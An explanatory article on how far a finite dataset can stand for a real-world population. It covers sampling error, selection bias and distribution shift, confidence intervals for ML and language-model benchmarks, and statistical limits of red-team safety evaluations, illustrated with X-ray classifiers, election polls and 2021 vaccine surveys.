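# Datasets as proxies for the real-world distribution: finite samples, shifting data and the limits of generalisation claims

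## What is a dataset supposed to stand for?

In machine learning, a dataset is a collection of recorded cases that developers use to build a model or to measure how well it works. A model is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as the name of the object in the photograph. In supervised learning, the most common arrangement, each case pairs an input with a label, the answer developers treat as correct. For example, a dataset for reading handwritten digits pairs each image with the digit it shows.

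People want a model to read new forms and envelopes, not the images in the dataset, which are already labelled. A score on a dataset therefore matters mostly as evidence about cases outside it, and the dataset serves as a proxy for those cases. The proxy is imperfect because the dataset is finite, the people who collected it could reach some cases more easily than others, and the world keeps changing after they stop.

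### Training, testing and average error

Developers usually split a dataset into a training set and a test set. They adjust the model until its outputs match the labels in the training set as closely as they can manage. They then measure the finished model on the test set, also called held-out data because they keep it out of training. They separate the two because a model can score perfectly on its training cases by storing their answers, and such a score is poor evidence of how it will perform on new cases.

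To get a score, developers choose a loss function, a rule that turns each output into a number that is larger the worse the output is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average loss over the test set is the test error. For a model f and a test set of n cases, with inputs x₁ to xₙ and labels y₁ to yₙ:

test error = [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)] / n

With the 0-or-1 loss, this is simply the share of wrong answers, and accuracy is the share of right ones.

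Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine learning textbook, call this average the empirical risk. They distinguish it from the risk, which is the average loss over a whole probability distribution of cases:

risk = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

Here X and Y stand for an input and its label, and E for the average over all such pairs, each weighted by how often it occurs. Anyone who has the model and the test set can compute the empirical risk. Computing the risk itself would require knowing the entire distribution, so the empirical risk serves as an estimate.

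Suppose a company has built a model that classifies chest X-rays as positive or negative for a certain disease. The company tests it on 1,000 X-rays, 200 of which show the disease. The model's sensitivity, the share of X-rays with the disease that it marks positive, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of X-rays without the disease that it marks negative, is also 90%.

| | Marked positive | Marked negative | Total |
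|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Disease absent | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The classifier is right on 180 + 720 = 900 images, so its accuracy is 90% and its test error 10%.

Generalising from those 1,000 images to any others requires an assumption, usually that the cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same distribution. Hardt and Recht use the eligible voters of the United States as an example. An i.i.d. sample would come from repeatedly picking a voter uniformly at random from the full list. Real surveys fall short of this because some voters are unreachable and others decline to answer. For some subjects there is no list, and Hardt and Recht point out that anyone who tries to take a random sample of spoken English sentences soon has trouble defining the population.

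Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out three conditions that together are enough to justify treating test error as an estimate of risk. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be i.i.d. draws. There must also be enough of them, because the average error over a few draws can be far from the risk (error bars indicate how close an average over 1,000 images is likely to be). Weaker conditions sometimes suffice. For data that arrive over time, for instance, statisticians can often replace the i.i.d. assumption with stationarity, meaning that the statistical pattern stays constant over time.

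A held-out test that meets every condition estimates the error only on the distribution its cases came from. Hardt and Recht describe generalisation in this sense as doing well on "more data from the same source". If the 1,000 X-rays all came from one hospital, a million more from there would let us estimate the error at that hospital to within a small fraction of a percentage point, but the error at a hospital across town would be as uncertain as before.

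### Four groups of cases behind one word

Much confusion comes from using "the data" or "the distribution" for several different things. In the X-ray example, the sample is the set of 1,000 images. The source distribution is what the same collection process would yield if it ran forever, with the same hospital, scanners and rule for deciding which patients get an image. (Hardt and Recht call a distribution "a sketch of a population", and scholars dispute whether a true one exists behind any dataset.) The target population is all the cases the company wants its claim to cover, perhaps every adult in the country whom a doctor sends for a chest X-ray. The deployment cases are those the classifier is used on after release, perhaps three years later, with newer scanners and a different mix of patients.

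TIMIT, an early speech dataset, shows how much a source can differ from a plausible target. It holds ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, according to *Datasets*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning. The speakers were native to American English, and most worked for Texas Instruments. About 70% were men, and the dataset's documentation lists 578 of the 630 as white. The makers also recorded a few people with foreign accents but left them off the published disc. A low error on held-out TIMIT speakers is good evidence about similar speakers, but much weaker evidence about everyone who might talk to a machine in the United States.

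How developers split a dataset also determines which of these differences a test can detect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) once released handwritten digits in which the training images came from about 2,000 Census Bureau employees and the test images from 500 high school students. A model's test error therefore reflected both how well it had learned the employees' handwriting and how well this carried over to the students'. MNIST, for years the standard dataset of digits, was made from this collection by shuffling the two groups together before splitting them, so that results would not depend on which group was used for training. The shuffle brought the test much closer to the i.i.d. assumption, but it also removed the only evidence in the data about how well a model carries over from one population of writers to another.

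### The gap written as a sum

Hardt and Recht offer a small identity as an aid to thought: the risk equals the empirical risk plus the difference between the two. It is trivially true, but it separates what developers can compute from what they have to worry about. The same device works across all four groups of cases. Let the target error be the model's average loss on the target population at the time of collection. Then:

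deployment error − test error = (source error − test error) + (target error − source error) + (deployment error − target error)

The source error and the target error each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave the left-hand side. The equation holds for any model and any data, as long as all four averages use the same loss. The three terms on the right-hand side are, in order, the sampling error, the selection gap and the distribution shift.

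Suppose the X-ray classifier, with its test error of 10%, has a source error of 11%, a target error of 15% and a deployment error of 17%. The sampling error is then 1 percentage point, the selection gap 4 and the distribution shift 2, for a total gap of 7. Terms can also be negative. If the test hospital specialised in hard cases, the target error might be only 8%, which would make the selection gap −3 points and the distribution shift 9, again totalling 7. The two situations call for different remedies, but a company that knew only the test and deployment errors could not tell which one it faced. A total near zero does not prove that the dataset is a good proxy, because large terms of opposite sign can cancel.

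The terms also differ in the evidence they require. Sampling error tends to shrink as the test set grows, and statisticians can bound it using the test set alone if the i.i.d. assumption holds. Adding images from the same hospital does not reduce the selection gap. Estimating that gap requires information from outside the dataset, such as labelled images from other hospitals or knowledge of how patients were selected. Distribution shift is even harder to measure in advance because the deployment cases do not yet exist at release.

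The selection gap depends partly on which target population the person making the claim chooses. A company that promises only to serve patients like those at the test hospital has a small gap by construction. The same 1,000 images can be a fair proxy for that claim but a bad one for a claim about the whole country.

### The score and the quality it measures

The sum compares one score across different groups of cases, so it leaves out a fourth gap, between the score and the quality that people care about. The labels in the X-ray test might record one radiologist's opinion, which is sometimes wrong. Accuracy gives a missed disease the same weight as a false alarm, although the consequences for the patient are very different. And doctors want patients to recover, which depends on much besides the reading of an image. These problems would remain even if all three terms of the sum were zero.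 The fourth gap has to be described in words, because there is usually no agreed scale for subtracting a test error from the quality of care.

Two terms from measurement theory help distinguish these problems. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. In *AI as a Sport*, a history of machine learning competitions, Orr and Kang (2024) apply the idea to datasets, asking whether a dataset represents the task it is a proxy for. External validity is the degree to which a finding holds beyond the data and setting it came from. The selection gap and distribution shift threaten external validity.

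Papers differ on whether to treat a badly chosen scoring rule as part of the same problem as an unrepresentative dataset. *Are We Learning Yet* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviews 107 survey papers on failures of evaluation. It distinguishes a learning problem, which is a particular dataset with a particular scoring rule, from a task, which is an abstract description such as "image classification". It uses "external validity" for the whole connection between the two, including cases where the scoring rule is the wrong one. Treating a badly chosen scoring rule separately is useful in practice because collecting more representative cases will not fix it.

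The Netflix Prize dataset had both kinds of problem. In 2006 the company, then a DVD rental service, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' star ratings 10% more accurately than its own system did. The dataset contained 100 million ratings made between 1998 and 2005. A team reached the goal in 2009, but Netflix never used the winning model. Orr and Kang report that the main reason was its complexity, since it combined 104 algorithms. But the business had also changed. Netflix had begun streaming in 2007, and by 2009 it could record what people watched, where they paused and whether they finished. Predicting what would keep them watching had become more useful than predicting how many stars they would give. Adding ratings from 2009 would have made the dataset more current, but it still would not have included this viewing behaviour.

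Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a benchmark score supports a wider conclusion only when combined with further assumptions. Whoever draws the conclusion should state these assumptions and look for evidence for and against each. In practice, researchers often leave them unstated, partly because of the field's history.

### How the test set came to define the problem

In the late 1950s, several American laboratories were working on machines to read handwriting, and each tested its methods on its own samples. Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs built a scanner and collected the 26 letters and 10 digits from 50 writers, a total of 1,800 characters. Woody Bledsoe and a colleague had reported 78.4% accuracy for one method. Orr and Kang recount that when Highleyman and Kamentsky tested this method on their own characters, its accuracy was 19.6%. Bledsoe asked for the data and received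 it by post on punch cards. He then used 40 of the writers for training and the other 10 for testing, in what may have been the first train-test split, and got an error rate of about 60%. Highleyman later offered copies to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage, but warned that the collection was an incomplete and temporary standard.

The practice became widespread only in the 1980s. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a major funder of American AI research, had seen many grand promises fail. In 1986 its programme manager Charles Wayne introduced what people now call the Common Task Framework: a precisely defined task, data shared by all participants, and scoring by a neutral body, NIST. The first version of TIMIT came out of this programme in 1988. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student, began putting datasets online in what became the UCI Machine Learning Repository.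 Funders could now follow progress on a graph, and researchers could compare new methods with earlier ones on the same cases.

These efforts produced the modern benchmark, a fixed dataset and scoring rule for comparing models. Freiesleben and Zezulka identify four parts: a learning problem, a dataset with a standard split, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Researchers used benchmarks far more freely than statistical theory allowed. Textbooks advised keeping the test set locked away until the end, but researchers put theirs on the internet for everyone to use, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt recalls in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

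Once a whole field competes on one dataset, the dataset becomes the working definition of the problem. For much of the 2010s, progress on the broad problem of image classification meant a higher score on a benchmark drawn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Of the benchmark's 1,000 categories, 118 are breeds of dog and only three are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan conclude that a sentence such as "the state of the art accuracy for image classification is 95%" is neither true nor false as it stands, because the number depends so heavily on the choice of images.

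They also explain that the field could tolerate this for so long because its scientific questions were mainly about algorithms, and only secondarily about the populations behind the datasets. A researcher who wants to know which of two methods is better can learn a good deal from running both on the same imperfect test set. But a hospital considering the X-ray classifier needs to know how often it will be wrong about the hospital's own patients, and for this the match between the dataset and those patients matters a great deal.

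## How much can a finite test set show?

Suppose the 1,000 X-rays are i.i.d. draws from the patients of the hospital that wants the classifier. Then any difference between the test error of 10% and the true error (the classifier's error on all such patients) is due to chance. Another 1,000 images might have given 9% or 11%. Statisticians can work out how large such differences usually are without knowing anything about X-rays.

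### Margins of error

With the 0-or-1 loss, each test case resembles the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability p, the true error. If someone repeated the test many times with fresh samples of n cases, the test errors would scatter around p. The standard deviation of that scatter is the standard error:

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

Nobody knows p, so in practice people use the observed test error instead. For the classifier this gives √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, the scatter is close to a normal distribution (the bell curve) when n is large. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the margin is 1.96 × 0.95 ≈ 1.9 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.1% to 11.9%. The 95% describes how often the method succeeds. If many hospitals each drew a sample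 and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error.

Hoeffding's bound, which dates from 1963, avoids the approximation:

P(|test error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The bound holds for any number of independent cases and any loss between 0 and 1. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives √[ln(40) / (2n)], which is 4.3 points for 1,000 images. The bound is wider because it must hold for any true error, including values near 50%, where results vary most.

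| Test cases | 95% margin, normal (test error 10%) | 95% margin, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8.3 points | ±19.2 points |
| 200 | ±4.2 points | ±9.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | ±4.3 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.6 points | ±1.4 points |

Both margins shrink with the square root of n, so halving a margin takes four times as many cases. This is a particular problem for subgroups. If only 50 of the images come from patients under 30, the margin for those patients is about 8 points, however precise the overall figure is. The classifier's sensitivity of 90% is also measured only on the 200 images that show the disease, so its margin is 4.2 points.

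Freiesleben and Zezulka note that error bounds can become much wider if developers have already used the test images to choose the model.

### Small tests of language models

The same arithmetic applies to language models, which developers usually test on sets of questions. Researchers have often published the scores without a margin of error. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

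In the influential paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), who works at the AI company Anthropic, proposed treating test questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. Evaluators would then use the central limit theorem to compute a standard error and print it in parentheses beneath each score.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, agreed that scores need error bars but objected to the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Many newer tests are that small because expert questions are expensive to write. The researchers simulated models whose true accuracy they knew, gave each one many random tests, and counted how often the interval contained that accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. The approximation also fails when scores are near 0% or 100%. A model that gets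 20 out of 20 questions right has an estimated standard error of zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even though 20 questions are too few to rule out a lower accuracy.

Wilson's interval, from 1927, fixes this by calculating a separate standard error for each candidate value of the true accuracy. It includes every candidate whose distance from the observed score is at most 1.96 times that candidate's standard error. For a score of 20 out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. For five errors in a subgroup of 50 X-rays, it gives an error rate between 4.3% and 21.4%, while the normal approximation gives 1.7% to 18.3%.

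Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian interval computed by updating a uniform prior over possible accuracies with the test results. Arawjo ran newer simulations for tests of 15 to 100 cases and also chose Wilson's interval for a single proportion. Both papers warn against using the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates the margin of error by repeatedly resampling the observed results, in small tests because its intervals were usually too narrow.

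The disagreement with Miller makes little practical difference for large tests. For all 1,000 X-rays, Wilson's interval is 8.3% to 12.0%, almost the same as before. Bowyer and colleagues don't give a sample size at which the normal approximation becomes safe, because it depends on the setting. But Wilson's interval is just as easy to compute, so there is little reason to risk using the normal approximation.

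### Cases that come in groups

Every margin so far holds only if the cases are independent. Suppose instead that the 1,000 X-rays came from 100 patients with 10 images each. If the classifier misreads one image of an unusual chest, it will probably misread other images of the same chest, so a patient's tenth image adds less information than the first.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

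design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups and 1 if they always agree. The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 images have an effective sample size of about 180 and the margin grows from 1.9 to 4.4 points. Taking more images of the same patients hardly helps, because as m grows, the effective size approaches but never exceeds the number of patients divided by ρ, which here is 200.

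Questions in language model tests often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or one question in several languages. Miller computed standard errors with and without an adjustment for such groups, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the adjustment raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. This roughly threefold increase means the test was about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the adjustment raised the standard error by only 10%.

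Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the design effect against repeated draws from real results. One experiment used a small mathematics model's results on GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school mathematics problems in which each template yields many variants. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. When the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about as wide, so it contained the model's true score only about half the time.

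Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from a separate pilot set of questions, which makes the design effect 7.7 for groups of ten and widens the interval by a factor of 2.8. The correction worked well on the tests with repeated templates, where the widened intervals contained the true value 93% to 98% of the time. The pilot matters because a test with very few groups gives little evidence about how much groups differ, and a test with one group gives none.

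The effect of correlation between test items varies a great deal. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and Qiu found that for a typical AI system the correlation within a project (ρ) was only about 0.03. Even so, 40 tasks from two randomly chosen projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark. An evaluator therefore has to estimate ρ for each test rather than apply a standard correction.

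### Fixed questions and sampled questions

A language model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so its score depends on chance in the model's answers as well as in the choice of questions. The margin of error should account for the choice of questions only if the score is meant to describe performance beyond the questions in the test.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-3, is built around this distinction. NIST's summary, *New Report*, defines benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as its performance across the wider set of similar questions. The two estimates may be nearly the same, but the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it allows for a different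 selection of questions.

Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, uses an extreme case to show how much the intervals can differ. A model that always solves half the questions in a benchmark and never solves the other half will score exactly 50% every time, so its benchmark accuracy has no sampling error. But if the benchmark's 100 questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the share of the pool that the model can solve is uncertain, with a margin of about ±10 points.

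Suppose an evaluator runs this model ten times on each question and treats the 1,000 answers as independent. The usual formula gives a margin of ±3 points, which is too wide for the fixed benchmark and far too narrow for new questions. Ye cites a study of real programming tests in which the pooled interval was also about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones.

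Repeated runs do help, up to a limit. Miller splits the variance of a score on n sampled questions, with K answers to each, into two parts:

variance = [variance between questions + (average variance within a question) / K] / n

The variance between questions reflects how much the model's chance of success differs across questions. The variance within a question reflects how inconsistent the model is on that question, and extra runs reduce only this part. If chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6. Running each question twice then cuts the total variance by a third, but even infinitely many runs would cut it by only two thirds. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) therefore advises evaluators of programming tests to start with two or three runs per problem, compute intervals by problem without pooling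 the runs, and use any remaining budget for more problems.

The NIST report also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. NIST tested them on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. These methods often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but they require more assumptions about the data. On one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model can do better on the published questions even when there is only weak evidence that it would do better on similar new ones.

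The fixed reading suits someone ranking models on a published set of questions, but anyone using a dataset as a proxy needs the sampled reading and its wider interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that, even with that interval, a population-level reading requires treating the test items as representative of the target population. Question writers rarely have a list of all possible questions to draw from at random, so "similar questions" usually means questions the same writers would have gone on to write.

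### Telling two models apart

A comparison between two models on the same cases can be more precise than either score alone. Suppose a second X-ray classifier gets 92% of the 1,000 images right, against 90% for the original. If the two had been tested on separate sets of 1,000 images, the margin of error on the 2-point difference would be 2.5 points, and the difference could easily be luck. But suppose both read the same images, and only one of them was right on just 60, the new one on 40 and the old one on 20. The images that both got right or both got wrong cancel out, so the margin falls to 1.5 points and the interval for the improvement runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points.

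Miller recommends this paired analysis and gives a formula for estimating how many questions a test needs. Under assumptions Miller considers reasonable, a test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time. Smaller benchmarks can distinguish models with very different scores, but a gap of a point or two on a few hundred questions is weak evidence that one model is better.

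### When a test finds no failures

For some failures, such as a chatbot giving instructions for a weapon, the hoped-for result is zero. When a test finds no failures, the standard error is also zero, so it can't show how high the true rate might be. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After zero failures in n trials, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 trials, this bound is about 0.3%.

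Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to red-team benchmarks, which are collections of prompts that try to make a model produce harmful output. AdvBench, a widely used one, has 520 prompts. A clean result on all of them bounds the harm rate at 0.57%, or about one in 174. That is useful, but for a severe harm even one in 1,000 could be unacceptable.

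Kaur then asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind about whether the model produces the harm on one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000. The chance of a clean result is 0.999⁵²⁰ ≈ 59% at the higher rate and 0.9995⁵²⁰ ≈ 77% at the lower one. The likelihood ratio, the first chance divided by the second, is 0.77. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the higher rate a probability of about 44%, which is only a small change. The evidence would still be weak if the alternative were a model that never produces the harm, because the ratio would be 0.59.

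Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can change the odds under a fixed testing budget. For a clean result, this ceiling depends on the number of prompts and the harm rate in question, so one can compute in advance how many prompts a claim needs. Kaur's figures in the table compare each rate with half that rate, except those in the middle column, which depend only on the rate itself.

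| Harm rate in question | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to keep the chance of a misleading clean result below 5% | Prompts to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The eight test suites that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Benchmarks of this size can support fairly strong claims about harms that occur about once in 100 prompts, and AdvBench meets all three standards in the table at that rate. They fall far short for harms that occur once in 10,000 prompts. If a test can have at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds when the harm's rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether are therefore wrong about common harms, and developers who cite a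 clean result as evidence about rare catastrophes claim too much.

How much evidence someone needs also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than delaying a safe one. This regulator would need a hundredfold change in the odds, which takes 915 prompts at a rate of one in 100 and 92,097 at one in 10,000.

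All of these figures assume independent trials, but red-team prompts are often paraphrases of one another or variations on a template. With groups of 25 prompts and a within-group correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. Using that number in the rule of three raises the upper bound from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur treats this substitution as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the dependence for formal reports.

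What counts as a trial also matters. Anthropic reported that its early model Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a reference refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But the company sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive single responses, and readers cannot calculate the rate per response from the published numbers.

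Evaluators can learn more from a more skilful search for harmful output than from a longer list of prompts. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a team of testers would get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt by that team would be as informative as a clean result on about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. Evaluators would have to measure the team's success rates on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. The attempt would count as one trial however many prompts the team tried, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

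### What more cases cannot repair

A larger sample reduces only the sampling error. Adding more X-rays from the same hospital does not change the selection gap or the distribution shift. Similarly, a red-team test that finds no harmful outputs does not put an upper limit on the harm rate in use unless there is reason to think its prompts resemble those that users will send. Kaur found that two popular benchmarks look little like ordinary requests.

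More cases can also fail to settle a question when the test varies too little in some other respect. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with the help of a scaffold, the software that connects a language model to its tools. Some models do better with one scaffold than with another, and most of the benchmarks tried only two or three scaffolds. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

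variance between models / (variance between models + model–scaffold variance / number of scaffolds)

where the model–scaffold variance measures how much a model's relative performance depends on the scaffold. If the two variances are equal and the test uses two scaffolds, reliability can never exceed two thirds. In the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analysed, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold very reliably, at 0.94 or above. A company choosing among those combinations already had enough tasks, while a researcher comparing the underlying models needed more scaffolds.

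## How does the way data are collected separate a dataset from its target?

People usually raise the selection gap by asking whether a dataset is "representative". The word has several meanings, and a dataset can be representative in one sense but not in another.

### Several meanings of "representative"

In 1979 and 1980 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four articles on how people use the word "representative" to describe samples. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) builds on that work. A representative sample may be a miniature of the population, with the same proportions of each kind of case, or it may cover the population's variety in any proportions. It may also be a typical case, or the product of a procedure free of selective forces, such as random sampling. Sometimes people use the word only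 as general praise for the data.

In 1895, the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær proposed to the International Statistical Institute that officials could study a miniature of the population instead of doing a full count. *Sample representation in the social sciences* attributes much of the scepticism he met to the lack of any justification for reasoning from the part to the whole. Kiær compared the sample and the population to a small barrel and a large one. If their contents matched wherever anyone could check, people could infer the rest of the large barrel's contents from the small one. But a sample that matches the population on age and occupation may still differ from it in other ways.

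In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the method of selection rather than to individual samples. With random sampling, a researcher who knows every person's chance of selection can estimate population averages, and the likely error, without checking each variable. Any one sample may still be unbalanced by chance.

Making a sample a miniature of the population can conflict with making it cover the population's variety. Suppose 5% of the country's patients are under 30, and the classifier misreads 20% of their X-rays and 10% of everyone else's. A test set of 1,000 images that matches the population by age has 50 from patients under 30. Its expected error is 10.5%, the same as the population's, but the margin of error for patients under 30 is 11 percentage points. A test set with 500 images from each group cuts that margin to 3.5 points, but its expected overall error is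 15%, well above the population's 10.5%. Chasalow and Levy note that Buolamwini and Raji use the term "user-representative" for datasets with equal groups like these.

A case chosen because it seems typical can also represent the whole poorly. For *Middletown*, a 1929 study of American life, Helen and Robert Lynd chose Muncie, Indiana, because they wanted a city "as representative as possible" of the country. They also wanted a homogeneous, native-born population, which they admitted was unusual in an American industrial city, and they left Black residents out of their results.

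In machine learning, "representative" often refers only to the dataset. Developers who split a collection at random may call the test set representative because it resembles the rest of the collection. Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word is rarely enough on its own. Anyone who uses it needs to say what the data represent and in which respects.

### How a slight preference becomes a large error

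The gap between a dataset and its target depends on how strongly selection into the dataset is correlated with the quantity of interest. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for this gap. Let y be the quantity of interest in a population of N cases, n of which are in the dataset. Let R be 1 for a case in the dataset and 0 for any other, so the average of R over the population is the sampling rate, f = n/N.

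The sample mean is the total of y over the included cases, divided by n. Dividing both numbers by N turns this into the population average of R × y, divided by f. Subtracting the population mean gives:

sample mean − population mean = [average(R × y) − f × average(y)] / f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and y, which equals their correlation ρ multiplied by their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √[f(1 − f)]. Dividing this by f leaves √[(1 − f)/f], which is the same as √[(N − n)/n]. With σ for the standard deviation of y, the result is:

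sample mean − population mean = ρ × √[(N − n) / n] × σ

This holds for any method of selection, random or not, as long as the recorded values are accurate. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is positive if cases with high values are more likely to get into the dataset and negative if they are less likely.

For a test set, y can be the model's loss on each case. The left-hand side is then the test error minus the target error, which combines sampling error with the selection gap. Suppose a classifier's error is 15% on a target population of a million X-rays and 10% on the 1,000 test images. Then σ is about 0.36 and √[(N − n)/n] is about 31.6, so a correlation ρ of only about −0.004 accounts for the whole 5-point difference.

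Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate on average. (The effective sample size for grouped cases in the previous section reflects only chance variation; this one includes bias.) A random sample of m cases has a typical squared error of about σ²/m, so:

effective sample size ≈ σ² / (sample mean − population mean)² = n / [(N − n)ρ²]

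The 1,000 X-rays have an effective sample size of about 51.

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. At a rough guess, pre-election polls reached up to 1% of the 231.6 million eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Meng compared a large election survey with the actual vote and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and answering the survey. At that correlation, the effective sample size of the 2.3 million responses is 1 / (99 × 0.005²), or about 400, a reduction of more than 99.98%.

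If voters are evenly split and 1% of them respond, the correlation means that about 0.95% of Trump's supporters respond, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The polls would then put Trump on 47.5%, 2.5 points too low, with a nominal margin of error of only 0.06 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

More responses of the same kind would not have helped. If the polls had reached 2% of voters, with response rates of 1.9% and 2.1%, Trump's share would still have been 47.5%. The correlation ρ would have strengthened to about −0.007, so ρ is not a fixed property of a collection process. Under what Meng calls the law of large populations, the error, measured in standard errors of a random sample, grows with the square root of N. This law applies to comparisons between studies with the same ρ, and there is no general reason to expect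 ρ to stay the same as a collection grows.

Size does help once a dataset covers most of the population. Meng compares records of 80% of a population with a 1% random survey that gets a 60% response rate. The records give the more accurate average unless their correlation ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. But records covering half the population, with a ρ of 0.05, have an effective sample size of only 400.

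Simple random sampling keeps ρ very small, typically about 0.00007 for a population the size of the American electorate. For other methods, nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because R is 1 for every case in it. Calculating ρ requires the population mean from another source, such as an election result.

### The vaccine surveys of 2021

American vaccination records provided another such check. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three online surveys with official Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

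| Survey | Usual number of responses | How it found respondents | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to households with known contact details | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A standing panel recruited by post | 4.2 points |

Harvard (2021) reported that the Facebook survey put vaccine uptake at 70% by the end of May, while the CDC's figure was 53%. An error of 17 percentage points gives an effective sample size of (0.53 × 0.47) / 0.17², or about 9. Bradley and colleagues calculated that it had already fallen below 10 in April. The survey's confidence intervals were too narrow to see on their graph and far from the CDC's figures. The much wider intervals of the Axios–Ipsos survey contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

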